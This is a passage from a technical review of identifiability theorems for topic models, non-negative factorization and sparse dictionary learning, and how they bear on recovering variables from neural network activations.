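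There is also a theoretical reason to expect anchors. Ding (2015), in *Learning mixed membership models with a separable latent structure*, argues that approximate separability is inevitable when a few latent variables generate data with many dimensions. For topic models, the result assumes that each topic is drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution, the usual random model for probability vectors. If the vocabulary grows fast enough compared with the number of topics, every topic almost certainly has a word that is nearly exclusive to it. A typical model has 50 to 100 topics and thousands or tens of thousands of words, so each topic has many chances to have such a word. But real topics are not independent draws. Closely related topics, such as two political scandals, share much of their vocabulary, and anchors are hardest to find for them.

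### Recovering topics without anchors

Methods that count how often three words occur together, instead of two, don't need the anchor assumption. But their guarantees require topics to be essentially uncorrelated, and topics such as politics and economics are correlated. Reliable counts of triples also need much more text. In 2015, Ge and Zou proposed instead to let a word act as an anchor for a small group of topics. According to *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023), many older anchor-word methods have no obvious extension to such weaker assumptions.

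Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016), in *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, use only pairs of words and allow topics to be correlated. Of the factorizations Q = ARAᵀ whose topics are non-negative and sum to 1, they choose the one with the smallest |det R|. They prove that this recovers the true topics if Q has rank r and the rows of A are sufficiently scattered. This is the minimum-volume idea of the previous section with the two factors exchanged. The words must be spread out, rather than the documents, and the method minimizes the volume of the topic proportions.

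With two topics, sufficient scatter is the same as separability, so the method returns the same wrong version of politics in the example where politicians talk about goals. With three or more topics, it can succeed even if no topic has an anchor.

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm against four anchor-word methods on two collections of news stories, TDT2 and Reuters-21578. They used the estimated topics to group the documents and measured how many ended up in the right news category.

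| Collection and number of topics | Anchor-free | Anchor-word methods |
|---|---|---|
| TDT2, 5 | 0.92 | 0.62–0.64 |
| TDT2, 25 | 0.74 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Reuters, 5 | 0.65 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Reuters, 25 | 0.47 | 0.26–0.37 |

In one run with five topics, the anchor-free method separated the Lewinsky scandal, a strike at General Motors, a space shuttle mission, the basketball finals and a school shooting in Arkansas. Arora and colleagues' method returned two topics about the Lewinsky scandal and none about the shooting. Its anchors included "predicts", "slipping" and "cleansing", which are unlikely to be unique to any of these stories.

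The advantage is large, but it is in grouping documents, not in the accuracy of the word probabilities. Huang and colleagues also kept only articles that belonged to a single category, so each document was much closer to having one topic than ordinary text is. On Reuters, one of the anchor-word methods found topics whose top words occurred together more often.

### From words to dimensions

The factorization is the same for a neural network, with activations in place of word frequencies.

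| Topic model | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Document | Input |
| Word | Dimension of the activation |
| Topic | Latent variable |
| Word probabilities of a topic | Direction of a latent variable |
| Topic proportions of a document | Code |
| Anchor word | Anchor dimension |
| Document with one topic | Pure input |

Networks are easier in one respect. An activation is a complete list of numbers rather than a small sample of words, so there is no sampling noise to average out over many inputs.

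The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. An anchor dimension is a property of the directions, while a pure input is a property of the codes, so neither implies the other. In the tennis example at the start, with directions (2, 0) for tennis and (1, 1) for French, both variables have pure inputs, but only French has an anchor, the second dimension. Tennis has none because the French direction is also nonzero in the first dimension.

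The difference matters for networks because anchors depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the activations changes every direction's entries and usually removes the anchors, but the codes, and therefore the pure inputs, stay the same. So the anchor assumption makes the most sense for layers where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

Negative entries in the directions are a further obstacle. The rows of anchor words are corners only because the other words' rows are mixtures of them with non-negative weights, which come from the entries of A. If some of these entries are negative, a row can lie outside the shape whose corners are the anchor rows. Looking for pure inputs among the columns of X requires only the codes to be non-negative, as in semi-NMF.

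Anchors also rule out superposition, because they require each latent variable to have a dimension to itself. Ding's argument that anchors are inevitable doesn't apply to superposition, because it relies on having far more words than topics.

Where anchor dimensions exist, they can prevent absorption. Suppose "dog" has direction (1, 0, 1) and "labrador" has direction (0, 1, 1). A text about a poodle then gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and a text about a labrador gives (1, 1, 2). As before, a dictionary with absorption, whose directions are these two activations, fits perfectly. But its second direction is non-zero in all three dimensions, so its first component has no anchor. If we apply the anchor-word method to equal numbers of the two texts, it picks the first two dimensions as corners and recovers the original directions.

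It would return the same directions, wrongly, for a network that really stored labradors along (1, 1, 2).

### Two anchors for each variable

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, extended the use of anchors to models that are not linear and allow negative values. In their model, dimension j of the data is

xⱼ = f(wⱼ ⊙ z)ⱼ + noise,

where z is the list of latent variables, f is a neural network, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list wⱼ works as a mask. A zero in it prevents the corresponding latent variable from affecting dimension j.

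Without non-negativity there are no corners to look for, so the theorem requires two anchors for each latent variable. Both must depend only on that variable and in the same way, for example on its square. Such a pair can be detected in the data because its two dimensions vary together more closely than either does with a dimension that is not an anchor for the same variable.

The first part of the proof shows that, if we know the anchors, any two solutions that fit the data equally well have the same latent variables, except that each variable may be transformed by its own invertible function. This is weaker than recovery up to scale, since the values may be stretched unevenly, but it rules out mixing one variable with another. The second part shows that the anchors can be identified from the covariances between dimensions. This requires that anchors covary more strongly with each other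 than with non-anchors, and that the covariance of any two latent variables be smaller in absolute value than the variance of each. Moran and colleagues explain that the condition on the latent variables fails if every article about sports also discusses politics and vice versa. An anchor word for sports would then be as closely correlated with an anchor for politics as with another anchor for sports.

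To fit the model, they built the sparse VAE. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that compresses data into latent variables and regenerates the data from them, and the sparse VAE adds a penalty that pushes the masks towards zero. They tested it on artificial data with seven dimensions, generated from two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, whose correlation was 0.6. Two dimensions were scaled copies of z₁, two were scaled copies of z₂, and the other three were z₁², sin z₂ and z₁z₂, all with added noise. The sparse VAE had five latent variables available, but it switched off three and recovered z₁ and z₂ with the other two. An ordinary VAE recovered z₂ fairly well but not z₁.

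In further tests the sparse VAE did better than the ordinary one at every correlation from 0 to 0.8, but its accuracy fell once the correlation rose above 0.4. The covariance condition can't explain this drop, because both latent variables had a variance of 1 and the condition therefore holds for any correlation below 1. The drop comes from estimating the model from limited, noisy data. The sparse VAE relies on its penalty to find anchors instead of the search over covariances used in the proof, and Moran and colleagues have no guarantee that training will reach the solution their theorem identifies.

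## Sparse dictionaries with more components than dimensions

Nearly all of the guarantees so far need linearly independent directions, and superposition makes independence impossible. If a layer with m dimensions stores r latent variables and r is larger than m, some non-zero list of coefficients v satisfies Av = 0. Then

A(z + v) = Az

for every code z, and even someone who knows A exactly can't tell z from z + v. Recovering A itself is harder still.

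Sparsity can take the place of independence. If every non-zero v with Av = 0 has many non-zero entries and z has only a few, then z + v also has many non-zero entries, so a limit on the number of active variables rules it out.

### Unique codes from a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Donoho and Elad coined the term in 2003 and used it to show when a sparse code is unique. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives the proof in a few lines.

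Suppose z and z′ each have at most k non-zero entries and produce the same activation. Then A(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so if it isn't zero, some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent. When the spark is larger than 2k, no such set exists, so z = z′.

The condition is also necessary for every code with k active variables to be unique. If 2k directions are linearly dependent, some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of this equation gives two different codes for the same activation.

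The spark can be at most m + 1, because any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are dependent. A dictionary with random Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. For such a dictionary in 512 dimensions, codes with up to 256 active variables are unique, however many directions the dictionary has.

Finding the sparsest code means searching over combinations of directions, which is NP-hard in general. But Bruckstein and colleagues explain that if the directions are far enough from parallel and the code is sparse enough, minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values gives the same answer, and this is a linear program. Some simple greedy algorithms also work.

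### Coherence and restricted isometry

Computing the spark is itself at least as hard as finding the sparsest code. A cheaper measure is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. Take p directions of length one and tabulate their inner products. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most μ in size, so if (p − 1)μ is less than 1, the diagonal dominates and the directions are independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique for

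k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

This bound is valid but conservative. If a dictionary consists of two orthonormal bases of a 512-dimensional space, its coherence is at least 1/√512, or about 0.044. The bound then guarantees unique codes for at most 11 active variables, while the largest possible spark would guarantee them for up to 256.

The spark also takes no account of near-dependence. Two directions 1° apart are independent, but replacing one with the other changes the code from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while changing the activation by only 0.017. For this reason, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, warn that finding sparse codes is in general unstable when the data are noisy, but show that it is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

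Restricted isometry is one way to state what structure is needed. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every z with at most 2k non-zero entries. In other words, any 2k directions are close to orthogonal. The left inequality implies that the spark exceeds 2k, since no such z except zero can give Az = 0. It also limits the effect of noise. If two codes with at most k active variables both reproduce an activation to within ε, they differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

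A random dictionary has this property with high probability once m is larger than a constant times k log(r/k). For a fixed k, the number of directions can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This makes superposition a plausible way to store information, at least when the dictionary is known.

### Three directions in a plane

An interpretability researcher does not know the dictionary. To see what difference this makes, take the three unit vectors at 120° from the first section:

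a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Any two of the dictionary vectors a₁, a₂ and a₃ are linearly independent, but all three sum to zero, so the spark (the size of the smallest linearly dependent set) is 3. A code with one active variable is therefore unique among codes that sparse, but codes with two are not unique, because a₁ + a₂ = −a₃ lets the same vector be written with a₁ and a₂ or with a₃ alone.

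If we also require non-negative codes, each activation has at most one code with two or fewer active variables. The dictionary directions cancel only when their coefficients are a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so two different codes for the same activation must differ by the same amount c > 0 in every entry. All three entries of the larger code would then be at least c, so it would have three active variables, one more than allowed.

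We could decode every activation unambiguously if we knew this dictionary. To see what happens when we have only the activations, we can compare the true dictionary with the rival directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1).

| Activation | Code using the true directions | Code using the rival directions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.87) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87, 0) |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1.37, 0.5) |
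| (−1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |

The rival dictionary reproduces every activation with non-negative codes and at most two active components. Any three vectors that positively span the plane (every point is a sum of them with non-negative weights) can do the same, because the wedges between neighbouring vectors cover the plane and each activation falls into one of them. The rival's codes are also unique, so unique codes don't imply an identifiable dictionary.

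The third row shows a pure input on which the rival needs two components instead of one. If such inputs are common, the true dictionary would use fewer active components in total, but a limit of two per input allows both dictionaries.

When three variables are represented in a two-dimensional space, any point in the plane can be produced by two active variables. If only one variable were active at a time, the activations would lie on three rays, and only the true directions would fit. In general, activations with k active variables lie in k-dimensional subspaces, one for each combination of variables. The dictionary can be identified from the data only if these subspaces don't fill the space.

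### Enough inputs on enough combinations

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this idea into a theorem for dictionaries of any size. Suppose the spark of A exceeds 2k, every code has at most k active variables, and the data contain enough inputs for each combination of k variables. Then any other dictionary with r directions that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k active components per input, is the same as A up to order and scale. The codes also agree up to order and scale. The theorem holds without any assumption about the other dictionary's spark.

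When k = 1, the proof needs only one input for each variable. Each activation is a multiple of both a true direction and a rival direction, so each true direction is parallel to a rival one. Two true directions can't be parallel to the same rival direction, because they would then be parallel to each other and the spark would be 2. The r true directions therefore match the r rival ones one to one.

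For larger k, let C be the number of ways to choose k variables out of r, and suppose that each combination has kC inputs, any k of which have linearly independent codes. The rival has only C combinations, so at least k of these kC inputs must use the same rival combination. Those k activations span the subspace of the true combination, so the rival combination spans the same subspace. Once all of the subspaces match, intersecting those that involve a given variable leaves only that variable's direction.

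This needs kC² inputs. If the coefficients are random, k + 1 inputs per combination are enough with probability 1. An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein required the same number, but it also assumed that no k + 1 activations lie in a k-dimensional subspace unless they share a combination. Cohen and Gillis (2019) point out in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that this comes close to assuming uniqueness.

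Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that r well-chosen combinations can be enough, so not every combination has to occur. For example, if the variables are arranged in a ring, the sets of k neighbours are enough. The main condition is that, for each variable, the combinations containing it have no other variable in common. "Labrador" fails this condition because every combination that contains it also contains "dog". The theorem also requires every variable to appear in equally many combinations.

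The table gives the counts for a small case with 16 variables, at most three of them active.

| Theorem | Combinations needed | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, specially constructed codes | 560 | 940,800 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, ring of neighbours | 16 | 17,936 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random coefficients | 560 | 2,240 |

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this size, with 16 random directions in eight dimensions. They generated 50,000 activations with three active variables each, so each combination occurred about 89 times. They matched the learned directions with the true ones and averaged the absolute cosines. An SAE that keeps only the three largest entries of each code scored 0.97, and a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty scored 0.63. The exact solution was unique for both, so uniqueness alone doesn't ensure that training finds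 it. Part of the gap may arise simply because the true coefficients were often negative and a ReLU encoder can't produce negative codes.

### Fewer inputs for complete dictionaries

Cohen and Gillis asked how much data is needed when the dictionary A is complete, meaning it has as many independent directions as the data have dimensions. There is no superposition in this case, and the codes are unique once A is known, so the only problem is to find A.

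When there are three variables and at most two are active at once, we can draw the activations as points in a plane, as in the section on non-negative factorization. The true directions are the corners of a triangle, and every activation lies on one of the three lines through its sides. To recover the dictionary, we have to find three lines that cover all the points.

Three points on each line may not be enough to determine the triangle. Cohen and Gillis drew nine points that lie on the lines of two different triangles, with three points on every line. This disproved a published theorem by Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki. Four points on a line do determine that line, because the three lines of any triangle that doesn't include it would each cross it at most once, and so could cover at most three of the four points. If the codes are non-negative, three points are enough, because a line can't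 meet the sides of a triangle at three separate points unless it runs along one of them.

The general theorem uses the same count. For each variable, the data must contain at least

⌊r(r − 2)/(r − k)⌋ + 1

inputs on which the variable is off, where the brackets mean rounding down, and any r − 1 of these inputs must be linearly independent. In total this takes on the order of r³/(r − k)² inputs. With 1,000 variables of which up to 900 may be active, about 100,000 well-spread inputs can be enough, whereas one input for every combination of 900 variables would already take more than 10¹³⁹.

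The theorem is less useful for very sparse codes. With 1,000 variables and at most 10 active per input, no data set can meet its condition. The theorem requires 1,009 inputs on which a given variable is off, any 999 of them linearly independent. Each other variable can be off on at most 998 of these inputs, because inputs that lack both variables lie in a 998-dimensional space, which cannot contain 999 independent inputs. The other 999 variables can therefore have at most 997,002 zeros in total across the 1,009 codes. But each code has at least 989 zeros among those variables, for a total of at least 997,901.

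Cohen and Gillis also consider what would change with more directions than dimensions. They suggest that for four directions in three dimensions, with two variables active at a time, it would be enough to identify four of the six planes, as long as each direction lies on two of them. This turns out to be false. Let the directions be

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1),

and suppose that the data contain only the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. Now keep the first and third directions, and replace the other two with (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The new directions span the same four planes, two at a time, so they fit every activation with at most two components. The direction (1, 1, 0) is a merge of the first two variables, and (0, 1, 1) is a merge of the second and third. More inputs with the same four pairs would not expose the mistake. Inputs with the pair 2–4 would, since the rival generally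 needs three components for them.

The dictionary is identifiable if all six pairs occur, with seven inputs each and no two of those seven parallel. Any plane other than a pair's true plane contains at most one of that pair's seven inputs, so the six planes of a rival dictionary can't cover all seven unless one of them is the true plane. Some codes remain ambiguous even though the dictionary is identifiable, because the spark is 4. For example, (1, 1, 0) is both the first direction plus the second and the fourth minus the third.

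### Replacing the count with a sum

All of these theorems limit the number of non-zero entries in every code. In practice, people usually minimise the sum of absolute values instead, as the SAE's penalty does. For a long time, most results about this objective were local, meaning they showed that the true dictionary is better than any dictionary close to it, but not that it is better than distant ones. For example, *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) gives conditions under which a complete dictionary is a local minimum, given on the order of r log r inputs.

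Hu and Huang (2023) obtained a global identifiability result for complete dictionaries by changing the objective in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*. They minimise the volume |det A| subject to X = AZ and require the absolute values of each variable's coefficients to sum to at most 1 over the data. This resembles minimum-volume NMF, except that the codes can have either sign.

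After rescaling the true codes so that these totals are exactly 1, the data must satisfy

Σ |w · z| ≥ ‖w‖

for every list of weights w, where the sum runs over the inputs and the two sides are equal only if w involves a single variable. Roughly, no mixture of variables may be less active overall than its length suggests. The rest of the proof follows the one for minimum-volume NMF. If a rival has codes WZ, the condition and the limit on totals keep every row of W to a length of at most 1, so no rival has a smaller volume. The directions can be as close to parallel as one likes, provided that they are independent.

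The pair "dog" and "labrador" also fails this condition. Let p be the share of dog texts that are about labradors. In the rescaled codes, "dog" minus p times "labrador" is zero on every labrador text, so its total is only 1 − p, while its length is √(1 + p²).

For random codes, Hu and Huang prove that the condition holds with high probability. They assume that each variable is active independently with probability p and has a Gaussian value with mean zero. The number of inputs must be of the order of r log r/(p(1 − p)), where r is the number of variables. For 1,000 variables that are each active 1% of the time, this is about 700,000. The result still holds if occasional inputs have many active variables. But independence is as strong an assumption here as it was for ICA, and a mean of zero doesn't suit variables such as "the text is about tennis", which are either absent or positive.

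Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, extend the approach to more directions than dimensions. They state that on the order of (r²/m) log(r²/m) random inputs are enough if each has fewer than m active variables. But their condition on the codes is too strong for this result. For any two variables, it requires one set of weights between −1 and 1, with one weight per input, that makes the weighted totals of both rescaled variables equal 1, and another set that makes one total 1 and the other −1. The first set exists only if the two variables have the same sign whenever both are active, and the second only if they have opposite signs. Both sets exist only if the two variables are never active together, so the condition covers only codes with one active variable.

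Sun and Huang's sample count for superposition doesn't follow from their proof, but the approach may still be sound. The proof uses the condition only for the true dictionary, although the condition is stated for all dictionaries of that size. In their test, with 20 random directions in ten dimensions, five active variables and 200 inputs, their algorithm recovered the dictionary almost exactly.

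### The price of a guarantee

For dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, the remaining theorems are those of Hillar and Sommer and of Garfinkle and Hillar, which require strong assumptions. The first is exact sparsity, meaning that every input's code must have at most k non-zero entries. Bruckstein and colleagues note that codes for real data rarely have many exact zeros and more typically have a few large coefficients among many small ones.

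We also have to know k. If we set it too high, the subspaces may fill the space, as they did in the plane, and wrong dictionaries then fit perfectly. Getting the number of directions wrong matters less. In the ring of 16 variables, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem still covers 14 of the true directions if the learned dictionary has 17 directions.

Hillar and Sommer assume there is no noise. Garfinkle and Hillar show that if the noise is below a threshold, the error in the directions is at most proportional to it. The constant in this bound depends on the angles between subspaces, and there is no known efficient way to compute it.

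The amount of data required is another obstacle. With 1,000 variables and k = 10 active at a time, k + 1 inputs for each combination of active variables would total about 3 × 10²⁴. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion activations. Garfinkle and Hillar reduce the number of combinations to 1,000, but their proof needs so many inputs for each one that the total is even larger.

We also can't check the conditions at this scale. Confirming by brute force that the spark of 1,000 directions exceeds 20 would mean examining about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 directions, and the problem is NP-hard in general. Checking Hu and Huang's condition is also NP-hard, even if we know the true codes. Coherence is easy to compute, but it gives guarantees only for very sparse codes.

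A dictionary may still be identifiable when these conditions aren't met, since they are sufficient but nobody has shown them to be necessary. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small cases, the counting step in their proof almost always succeeded with a small fraction of the inputs their theorem requires.

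## Whether a network's activations meet these assumptions

A trained network may not satisfy the conditions of the recovery theorems. Its activations can be negative, its layers are nonlinear, and some of the concepts it stores may not lie along a single direction.

### Negative activations

Negative activations rule out NMF but not semi-NMF, which requires only the codes to be non-negative. The drawback of semi-NMF is that, with two or more components, its exact solutions are never unique. For any ε > 0,

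a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ = a₁(z₁ + εz₂) + (a₂ − εa₁)z₂,

and the new coefficients are still non-negative. NMF excludes this rival whenever a₂ − εa₁ has a negative entry. Semi-NMF never does, so it needs a further rule for choosing among the exact solutions, such as minimum volume.

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) study when each hidden neuron of an autoencoder depends on only one latent variable. The neurons' activities are linear functions of the latent variables plus an offset, can't be negative, and must allow exact reconstruction. The analysis concerns the network that meets these constraints with the smallest sum of average squared activity and λ times the squared weights.

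Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each have a mean of zero and range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons, s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, each need an offset of 1 to stay non-negative. A mixed neuron, s₁ + s₂ + b, needs b to be large enough to cancel the lowest value of the sum. The variances add the same amount to the mean squared activation in both cases, so only the squared offsets differ. They total 1² + 1² = 2 for the separate neurons and b² for the mixed one. If both variables are ever −1 together, b must be 2, so b² is 4 and the mixed neuron has the higher mean squared activation. If the sum never falls below −1.4, b can be 1.4, so b² is 1.96 and the mixed neuron's total is lower.

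For variables stored in perpendicular directions, Dorrell and colleagues proved that the best network keeps the variables apart if and only if

(min w·s)² + Σ wⱼwₖ cov(sⱼ, sₖ) > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every list of weights w that involves more than one variable. The minima are over the data, and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different variables. Each variable is centred on its average and, if necessary, flipped so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum.

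### Range independence

This condition holds whenever the variables are range independent, meaning that fixing some of them at an extreme, such as off, doesn't change the range of the others. For variables that are either on or off, every combination has to occur somewhere in the data, however rarely. Range independence is much weaker than the statistical independence that ICA requires. "Tennis" and "Wimbledon" are strongly correlated, yet they are range independent as long as some texts discuss tennis without Wimbledon and others discuss Wimbledon as a place to live.

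Dorrell and colleagues state the requirement for pairs of variables, but checking pairs isn't enough when there are three or more variables. Suppose there are three variables, each text has either exactly one or all three of them on, and these four possibilities are equally common. Every pair then shows all four combinations of on and off, and the variables are uncorrelated. But the three are never all off, so if on is 1 and off is −1, their sum never falls below −1. For equal weights, the condition would then require 1 > 3, which is false.

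The variables for dogs and labradors aren't range independent, and they also fail the condition. Suppose 20% of texts mention a dog and half of those mention a labrador. For the weights (1, −1), which describe a neuron for dogs other than labradors, the left side of the condition is −0.15 and the right side is 0.05. The best network therefore mixes the two variables, as a dictionary with absorption does.

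The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on images with a single lit pixel to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When all combinations were equally common, each hidden neuron specialised in one of the two variables. Removing combinations at the corners of the 9 × 9 grid of combinations made the neurons mix the two variables. Removing the diagonal, or correlating the variables while keeping every combination, had much less effect.

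The hidden layer specialised only when training included the constraints on sign, activity and weights. In ordinary networks, ReLU and weight decay (a standard penalty on squared weights) roughly match the sign and weight constraints, but training doesn't usually penalise activity, and the theorem depends mainly on that penalty. The theorem also gives a single input too much influence, because it requires exact reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best network ignored very rare inputs.

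### Directions at an angle

In a real layer the directions are rarely perpendicular. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, use the same kind of autoencoder to decompose activations x = As, where A can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. They proved that it recovers the variables in s if and only if the convex hull of the centred codes (the smallest convex shape around them) contains the ellipse xᵀF⁻¹x = 1 and touches it only along the axes. The matrix F is

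F = λDAᵀAD − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables, and D is a diagonal matrix that makes each diagonal entry of F equal to (min sⱼ)². The ellipse therefore always extends the same distance along each axis. Its tilt depends on the correlations between variables and on the angles between their directions. The tilt can prevent recovery that would succeed with perpendicular directions, or allow recovery that would fail with them. In the example of dogs and labradors, recovery still fails except by an exact coincidence.

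Rarely active variables tolerate very little overlap. Take two independent variables, each on for a share p of inputs, whose unit-length directions have a positive cosine ρ. For small λ, the condition works out to ρ < p, and larger values of λ make it stricter. If each variable is on for 1% of inputs, a cosine of 0.02 is already too much, even though all four combinations occur. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size. When directions overlap, letting two neurons share the variables reduces the weights, and sharing adds little activity if the variables are seldom on together. (The mixing should be slight when the overlap is slight.)

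*Convex Efficient Coding* describes this as the first necessary and sufficient condition for a form of semi-NMF. Its proof works by optimising the inner products between the codes of different inputs instead of the codes themselves. This makes the problem convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. But the theorem doesn't cover superposition, because it requires independent directions, and checking its condition requires already knowing the variables.

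### Semi-NMF in real networks

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It decomposes the activations inside the MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so each component is a weighted group of neurons. The algorithm alternately updates A and Z to reduce the squared error, and keeps only the largest entries of each direction so that a component involves few neurons. None of the uniqueness theorems above covers this way of choosing a solution.

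One test of whether a component detects a concept used GPT-4o-mini to describe the inputs that most activated the component, then to write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the components matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. The results were similar to those of large public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than those of SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of components.

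In the steering test, a component was amplified while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for expressing the concept and for fluency, and each component's final score was its best across seven strengths and two signs. Semi-NMF did better than the SAEs at every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method that takes the average activation on sentences about the concept and subtracts the average on neutral sentences.

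These results show that the components are meaningful and affect behaviour, but the same could be true of a component that merges several variables. The main comparisons used only 100 components per layer, and the largest decompositions had 400. If a layer stores thousands of variables, either most of these components blend several variables or the decompositions leave variables out.

For example, Shafran and colleagues found that the seven components for the days of the week shared a group of neurons and that each also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Thursday raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the other days' scores by between −1.7 and 0.6.

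The network may store a general variable for "day of the week" and seven specific ones, in which case the "Thursday" component merges two variables. Or it may store only seven variables, whose directions overlap. The intervention can't distinguish these cases, because neurons shared by the seven day directions would raise the outputs for all seven names in both.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer*, Hu, Duan and colleagues (2025) build non-negativity into the network instead. They replace the last layer of an image classifier with a product of non-negative features and non-negative weights. Both are random variables with gamma priors, which lets the layer express uncertainty. Without the randomness, the layer reduces to NMF.

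On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.0%. Hu and colleagues also measured how much information about the image each feature carried that the other features lacked. The average rose from 0.23 to 0.44 (raw values multiplied by 100). This suggests the features became less redundant, but it doesn't test whether they match any true variables.

Their theoretical guarantee doesn't settle the matter either, because it omits a condition. Citing Gillis and Rajkó, they state that a feature is identifiable if one class depends on it alone and enough of the weights are zero. The feature itself must also contain zeros, to stop the cone from widening. The activations (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) from the section on non-negative factorization are a counterexample to the guarantee as stated. If those two points are the features and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the weights, both stated requirements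 hold, yet infinitely many other factorizations fit.

### Why a layer might be linear in its variables

Non-negative codes are of little use if activations aren't sums of directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether they are by showing a vision model pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of both together. The sum of the activations for the first two pictures pointed in roughly the same direction as the activation for the third. Over ten such examples, the effect was significant in the activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). However, they measured it by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The activation for the combined picture could equally have been the average of the other two, in which case each variable's coefficient would shrink whenever another variable was present.

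Zhou and Klindt derive linearity from how classifiers learn. In their model, a fixed, invertible and possibly very nonlinear process turns the latent variables z into an input. The probability of each label is softmax(Wz), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The network turns the input into m activations, h(z), and its last layer computes softmax(Uh(z)). Let r′ be the number of independent combinations of the latent variables that affect the labels.

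If m is at least r′, the network can match the true probabilities exactly, and it does so at the global minimum of the training loss. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two labels, y and y′, removes the normalisation and leaves

(u_y − u_y′)·h(z) = (w_y − w_y′)·z,

where u_y and w_y are the rows of U and W for label y. The right side is linear in z for every pair of labels, so the part of h(z) that the last layer reads must be linear too. In full, h(z) = Az + ν(z), where the last layer ignores ν(z), which can be any function.

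The activations are thus linear in the latent variables because of an assumption about the labels. If the log-probabilities were linear in other quantities, such as products of the latent variables, the same proof would show that the activations are linear in those quantities. The theorem also concerns the last hidden layer, while much interpretability work decomposes earlier layers, whose activations pass through further nonlinear layers before they affect the output. Anyone who decomposes the full activations must also deal with ν(z).

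A language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) is also a classifier, with one class per token. Earlier identifiability results for next-token predictors rely on the same equation, but they compare two trained models rather than a model and the truth. If two models give every possible next token the same probability after every text, the equation holds with one model's activations on each side. If the differences between token vectors also span the space of activations, one model's last-layer activations are a linear function of the other's. This can be true even if neither model's activations are linear in variables such as "the text is about tennis".

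### Too few dimensions

Zhou and Klindt proved that the best h is generically nonlinear when m is smaller than r′. A linear map into too few dimensions sends many different values of z to zero, where the last layer gives every label the same probability even though the true probabilities vary. A nonlinear map can lower the loss by moving the activations for these inputs.

They tested this with eight latent variables, 64 labels and 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 activations. One network computed its activations linearly, and the other was nonlinear, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They drew the latent variables from an exponential distribution, a Gaussian distribution or the surface of a sphere, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. With fewer than eight activations, the nonlinear network always matched the true probabilities better than the linear one, but the gap shrank as the number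 of activations approached eight. With eight or ten, both networks matched them almost perfectly.

The theorem assumes that the latent variables fill an open region of their space, so that every small change to every variable is possible. Variables that are exactly zero on most inputs don't meet this assumption, and none of the three distributions in the experiment has such zeros. So although the theorem seems to count against the idea that networks store variables linearly in superposition, it doesn't cover the sparse case, where Elhage and colleagues found superposition.

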